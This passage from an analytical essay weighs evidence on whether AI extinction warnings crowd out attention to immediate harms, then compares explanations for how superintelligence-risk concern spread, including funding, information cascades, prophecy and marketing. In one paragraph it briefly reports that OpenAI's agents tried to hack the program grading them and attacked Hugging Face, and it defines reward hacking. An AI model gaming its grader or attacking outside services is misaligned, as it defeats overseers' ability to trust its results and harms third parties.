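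Grants are the easiest sign of attention to count. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the foundation gave the league $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That month it also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research. Its 2021 grant to the institute was $1 million over three years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, but didn't say over how many years.

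These figures are evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction quickly deprived such groups of money. They don't show what the groups would have received without the warnings, because ChatGPT had made donors more interested in AI of every kind. Much of the money for work on extinction also came from donors such as Open Philanthropy, who might never have funded work on bias. A fall in grants for immediate harms at a foundation that funds both kinds of work would be much better evidence of competition, and data covering more than a few months of 2023 would also help.

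Google searches show a similar pattern. An analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite followed searches for 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright and well-known critics such as Bender, from January 2022 until late 2023. It estimated how searches for each topic changed with interest in existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI as a whole. As interest in existential risk rose, searches for "AI ethics" and copyright fell somewhat, searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose, and searches for the other ten topics showed no clear change. These estimates are only right if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a period with so much AI news. People also look up copyright for reasons unrelated to AI. The searches therefore show no sign of a general loss of interest in immediate harms, although the small fall for "AI ethics" is consistent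 with the claim that talk of extinction distracts from them.

### News coverage

The content analysis of British headlines from early 2023 found many warnings of impending danger, but did not show what other coverage they had displaced. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares the risks covered in news articles and research papers, and finds that the news puts more weight on tangible harms to society, including misinformation, misuse and damage to jobs and the environment. Misinformation was more prominent in the news than in research papers, where it ranked seventh among the risks and 46% of papers mentioned it. The press therefore doesn't seem to cover only extinction, though article counts give little information about which stories reached the front page.

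To test for distraction, researchers would need counts from before and after the warnings of 2023, and the result could depend on what they count. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI one year, 40 of them on immediate harms, and 200 the next year, 60 of them on immediate harms. The share on immediate harms has fallen from 40% to 30%, but the number has risen by 50%. Critics of the warnings could correctly cite the fall in share, and defenders the rise in number.

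### Legislation and summits

Officials have clearly acted on AI's immediate harms in some cases, which suggests that talk of extinction has not taken over politics. Swoboda and colleagues point to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, partly because he thought it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised systems.

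Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the open letters. The bigger problem is that they give examples instead of a count. A few laws on deepfakes refute the claim that politicians ignored immediate harms, but they don't refute the claim that politicians would have passed more such laws without the talk of extinction.

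Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, find signs of influence in Europe. The president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023, and a year later the Commission appointed Bengio to help lead work on its code of practice for AI. Both are evidence that concern about catastrophe gained attention in Brussels, but they don't show that discrimination or privacy received less.

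The critics have a stronger case about summits, because a conference has a fixed number of sessions. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit that leaves habitat loss to others. The organisers' explanation is reasonable for one meeting, but it depends on the other processes getting as much of ministers' time.

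*Nature*'s complaint about who gets to speak is harder to judge. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics and campaigners signed the extinction statement alongside executives, and that executives are prominent in many policy debates because they are rich and powerful. Both points are fair, but a list of signatories doesn't show whom ministers listened to. Attendance lists and speaking times from government meetings before and after May 2023 would be better evidence, especially if they showed how many speakers came from the Global South.

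## Competing explanations of why the idea spread

Commentators offer five main explanations of how the idea of superintelligence risk spread from a small online group to national polls. People may have found the arguments sound and seen later events confirm them. They may have adopted the view of someone they trusted, or responded to a vivid story that resembles prophecy. Donors may have paid for a community that kept repeating the claim, and AI companies may have promoted the idea because it makes their products seem powerful.

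How the idea spread doesn't settle whether the risk is real. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer are right, though they learned it from doctors and have never read a study of it. But the way a belief spread does affect how much its popularity counts as evidence. When ten experts accept an argument, their agreement is better evidence if each of them checked it than if one did and the other nine adopted that expert's conclusion.

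| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Sound arguments, confirmed by events | Newcomers become more concerned when they hear the arguments, and concern rises after relevant events |
| Trusted endorsers | Concern rises when respected people speak up, even if they add no new reasons |
| A vivid and familiar story | Dramatic versions persuade more people than dry ones |
| Donors and the community they fund | Concern grows after the money arrives, and mostly where it goes |
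| Company interest | Executives give warnings that help their companies and avoid those that cost them money |

### Sound arguments and later events

Ozy Brennan defends the simplest explanation in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan argues that people who worry about AI disagree with their critics about facts more than about philosophy. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

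The early history gives this some support, because several people reached similar conclusions before the subject had donors or companies. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, Norbert Wiener wrote that as machines become more capable, the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". But the mathematician John von Neumann considered the idea of runaway AI in the mid-1940s and rejected it, according to Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025).

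Among AI researchers, the argument also became easier to test. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credits the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning their concerns into technical research. That paper, which Dario Amodei co-wrote, set out five problems, including "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program that graded them. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the September 2026 poll, cites the agents' attack on Hugging Face as a reason why the alarm was no longer only theoretical.

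Newcomers at the Harvard talk raised their estimates when they heard the arguments, which fits this explanation. The evidence about events is mixed. Researchers brought forward their forecasts of when machines will outperform people, but the share of American voters who thought AI could endanger humankind was the same in October 2026 as in August 2025.

A bigger difficulty is that most worried people have probably never encountered the argument in detail. Many Americans were already worried in 2015, when very few can have read Bostrom's book. Even most of the AI experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. Good arguments may explain why some specialists became concerned, but much of the wider public's concern must have come from something else.

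Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, thinks the arguments for superintelligence risk were never good. He objects that Bostrom does not explain how superintelligence would emerge, and that software built to pursue one goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. The second objection misses the point of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which is that power is a means to whatever goal the system already has. Still, thoughtful readers can reject the argument, so its quality alone can't explain why others accepted it.

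### Following people one trusts

Karnofsky's account is the best evidence for the role of endorsement, because he had known the argument for years and changed his mind when he saw how others received it. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in a 1992 model how this kind of influence can lead sensible people to copy one another into a mistake. In what they called an information cascade, people follow earlier people's choices and disregard their own evidence.

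Suppose people decide one at a time whether superintelligence risk is serious. Each has a private signal, such as a hunch from working with computers, that is right 60% of the time. Each can also see what earlier people decided, but not why.

1. The first person has nobody to copy and follows their own signal.
2. The second person also follows their own signal. If it conflicts with the first person's choice, the evidence is one against one, and in this version of the model undecided people trust themselves.
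3. If the first two people agree, the third copies them. Even if the third person's own signal points the other way, it is outnumbered two to one.
4. The third person's choice therefore reveals nothing about their signal. The fourth person faces the same lead of two and copies as well, and so does everyone after that.
5. If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

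The chance that the first two people are both right is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that they are both wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the remaining 48% of cases they disagree and the process starts again with the same odds. The probability that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore:

0.16 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.31

A crowd of a million people who copy earlier decisions would be wrong 31% of the time, only slightly better than one person's 40%. If 101 people followed their own signals and then voted, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Copying wastes nearly all of that information because it begins after an average of about four people have decided, so a thousand later signatures would add no information.

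The model applies to dismissal as well as belief. Before 2014, an AI researcher who privately found the argument plausible could see that respected colleagues ignored it and conclude that they must have a good reason. Karnofsky made this inference. The success of Bostrom's book may have started a cascade of belief or ended a cascade of doubt, and the model gives no way to tell which cascade was mistaken.

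It also leaves out the fact that people can read the arguments themselves. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people see only others' choices, whereas anyone can buy *Superintelligence* and look for a weak step in its argument. In the model, a lead of two makes the popular answer 69% likely to be right (0.36 ÷ 0.52). Anyone whose own reading of the arguments is right more often than that should ignore the crowd. But nobody knows how accurate such readings are, because no superintelligence exists to check them against. Two people who read the same book may also share its mistakes, so their judgements are less independent than the model assumes.

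Opinion is also less uniform than it would be in a cascade. Researchers still disagree widely about the danger, and long debates in the Forecasting Research Institute's project barely changed the forecasters' views.

Endorsement may not be enough to persuade the public either. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious describes telling people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because others had issued warnings. It concluded that this message failed to make a plausible case. Different messengers might have done better. Respondents supported all six of the policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

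### Prophecy and science fiction

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest comparison between AI and prophecy in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In both the apocalypses and these books, a flawed world gives way to a perfect one, and people exchange their mortal bodies for better ones. In the books, the new bodies are machines to which people upload their minds.

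Geraci wrote mostly about hope, four years before Bostrom's book came out, but others have extended the comparison to fear. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI's harms, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the people trying to build AGI share a set of beliefs that includes both a paradise and an apocalypse. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises their account in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a machine with the right values solves every problem, while one with the wrong values brings doom. Grba mentions a common joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks".

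A religious pattern could help an idea spread. Listeners already know the plot, so they remember it easily. The pattern also gives believers a part in the most important events in history, and it requires no technical knowledge, unlike a warning about biased training data.

But the resemblance also put people off, including academics who did not want to look like cranks and students who found *AI 2027* too much like science fiction. Experiments with vivid accounts also had mixed results. Johanna's frightening article raised risk perception, but Aschenbrenner's scenario had no clear effect on experts. Films such as *The Terminator* may have helped ordinary people picture a hostile machine while making researchers reluctant to discuss one.

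Ruby Thelot goes further in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech programme. Because the warnings resemble older prophecies, Thelot concludes that they matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That does not follow, because an astronomer who found an asteroid on course for Earth would also be predicting fire from the sky, and officials would still have to check the calculation. The resemblance might explain why an audience is receptive, but only evidence about AI can show whether the warning is wrong.

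Brennan replies more cheerfully to the charge that the community is religious. Atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, Brennan argues, and if working together for a better one makes a community religious, Brennan is "all for religion". This is a fair defence of the community's motives, but it doesn't address the worry that people who find meaning in a belief are slow to give it up.

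### Donors and the community they fund

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton make the strongest case that money was a cause. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they study the people behind AI safety research, whom they call an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

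The paper's introduction describes an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student society that reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about the future of AI, and decides to spend her career on the risks. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads papers from the same forums in the evenings. Eventually she notices that this community has influenced her biggest decisions and is influencing industry, universities, the press and governments.

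Donors can pay for every stage of this path. Open Philanthropy funded much of the field, and for a while the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried did too, through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt in 2022, but Ahmed and colleagues observe that the community survived, so it did not depend on any one donor.

Such a community may mistake repetition for confirmation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the Princeton study as warning that close networks and shared jargon may produce a "monoculture" that relies heavily on trust and reputation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that the community developed mainly outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers escaped some of academia's drawbacks by leaving it, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

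Gebru and Torres make a broader accusation against TESCREAL, their acronym for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future matter greatly to ethics). They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into them. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, says that the resulting effort to build AGI uses "the language of 'safety'" to avoid accountability for harming marginalised groups.

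Their theory is mainly about why people want to build AGI, and it explains belief in the danger less well. Their list of billionaires includes both Dustin Moskovitz, who funds work on AI risk, and Marc Andreessen, who compares concern about that risk to religion. Ideas shared by people who believe in the risk and people who dismiss it can't explain why they disagree. Brennan makes a similar point about Andreessen and Yudkowsky, who share assumptions about how strange and important AI will be but draw opposite conclusions. Historical roots in eugenics are a reason to look hard at a movement's attitudes to intelligence and disability, but they aren't evidence about what a superintelligent machine would do.

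Brennan also thinks that much of the behaviour Torres finds sinister is normal. Raising money, advising people how to talk to journalists and courting influential communicators are things that "all social movements do", including the campaigns against smoking and for civil rights. Brennan's argument answers the suggestion of a conspiracy, but in making it Brennan concedes that organised effort helped the idea spread.

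The main donor, Open Philanthropy, has also paid people to disagree with it. In March 2023, it invited essays that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. According to Schukraft (2023), who announced the results, it received 135 entries and gave prizes of up to $50,000. It gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters generally thought extinction by AI very unlikely. A donor that wanted only agreement would probably not have rewarded that report. But one prize can't support a critic's career, and the prizes were tiny compared with the more than $100 million in grants for work on the risk.

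The funding also came too late to explain all of the concern. Wiener, Good and Vinge gave their warnings decades before these donors began giving, and the public was already worried in the spring of 2015, when the big grants had barely begun. Donations are a much better explanation for why hundreds of people now work on the problem than for why so many Americans fear it.

### The marketing explanation

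In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling says AI chief executives' warnings are "part fundraising", part self-justification, part bid for attention and "probably a little part ego". The academic article *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI* argues that the main effect of the long tradition of speculating about machine intelligence has been to "legitimise and mythologise" the newest machines and their wealthy owners. On this view, investors will pay more for a company that might be building something powerful enough to end the world.

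The timing of warnings sometimes fits a financial motive. Amodei published a long warning in January 2026, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion. But a company that often raises money and often gives warnings will sometimes do both within a few weeks, whatever its motives.

Other evidence does not fit well with the explanation that AI executives talk about danger to attract investors. Kommersant reports that Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Postponing the sale would be a strange choice if he were using the danger to attract investors, although a company can have several reasons for a delay and announce only the most flattering one. Amodei had also been writing about AI accidents since 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

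Warnings can also hurt business. Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), an opinion column by a sceptic, suggests that Harvard Business School teach Amodei and Altman as an example of how not to sell a product. The columnist blames them for a "moral panic" that has made AI a political liability. He also accuses Elon Musk of "regulatory capture", which means getting rules that help one's own company and hinder its rivals. Both complaints could be true, since a warning could frighten customers and still lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

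Executives also face a real difficulty. If they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", as Axios puts it in another article. Critics would probably accuse them of hiding the danger if they said nothing. Even people who quit face this suspicion. Coxon had just given up his job and insisted his warning was not a marketing ploy, but some commentators did not believe him, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, a Polish news report.

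In its September 2026 poll, Politico asked Americans about these motives. The Express Tribune reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and roughly a quarter chose neither answer. Landymore calls the doubters "a loud minority" and concludes that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying". The poll doesn't support that conclusion, because only about half thought the leaders were sincere, and people can think a leader is sincere but wrong.

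These percentages are not evidence of the executives' motives. Almost none of the 2,064 respondents can have met Amodei or Altman, or seen a memo about why their companies publish warnings. They had to judge from headlines and their general opinion of rich people in technology, so they would judge a sincere executive and a cynical one the same way if both had the same public record. The half who believe the executives are sincere are no better informed. Internal emails, or a record of what executives said in private before they had anything to sell, would be much better evidence.

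An executive can also be sincere and still welcome the publicity. The poll can show how much people trust the messengers, which matters if endorsement is spreading the idea. To show that trust produces concern, Politico would have to compare the two groups' answers about the risk. Even then, a difference might arise because people who already feared AI were more likely to believe a warning about it.

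### Doubt can serve interests too

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, applied the same suspicion to the other side in his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*. The tobacco industry spent decades encouraging doubt that smoking causes cancer, and Baum argued that AI companies could have a similar reason to play down superintelligence, since doubt would help them avoid regulation. He expected such a campaign to work well, because the subject is uncertain and there are plenty of sincere sceptics to quote. He did not claim that this had already happened on any scale, and he thought most of the scepticism he saw was honest intellectual debate.

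By September 2026, people were using doubt about superintelligence risk for political ends, though the loudest were politicians rather than the companies Baum had worried about. The L.A. Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026) quotes President Trump calling the warnings a "hoax" by his opponents and comparing them to a global warming "scam". His adviser David Sacks spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign", and Vice-President Vance called the industry's own requests for regulation a "Trojan horse".

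The columnist attributes Trump's position to money. AI investment is supporting the American economy, and many pension funds will soon have to hold shares in OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies go public, so regulation that scared investors could cost ordinary voters money before an election. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference about motive, like the suspicion that Amodei is selling shares. Trump may think the danger is exaggerated. Even if he doesn't, a politician's use of doubt does not weaken the careful objections that an honest sceptic such as Davis has made to Bostrom's argument.

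### Which explanations can hold together

Most of the five explanations can be true at once, because they apply to different people at different times. Karnofsky's case involves three of them. The argument interested him, its reception changed his mind, and his organisation's money then helped build the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied. In his case, endorsement came before the funding, although the funding later produced more people who could endorse the claim.

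The explanations conflict only in their strongest forms. Donors did not create the concern, because it existed before them. The warnings were not only marketing, since professors with nothing to sell also signed them. But the arguments did not spread entirely on their merits either, since Karnofsky needed to see how others reacted to them.

An experiment could separate some of these causes for new readers. Researchers could give thousands of people the same article about superintelligence, randomly assigning each reader a version signed by a scientist, an AI chief executive, a donor-funded charity worker, or nobody. Since the arguments would be identical, any difference in concern would come from the name. A second test could keep the name fixed and compare versions with and without the apocalyptic imagery.
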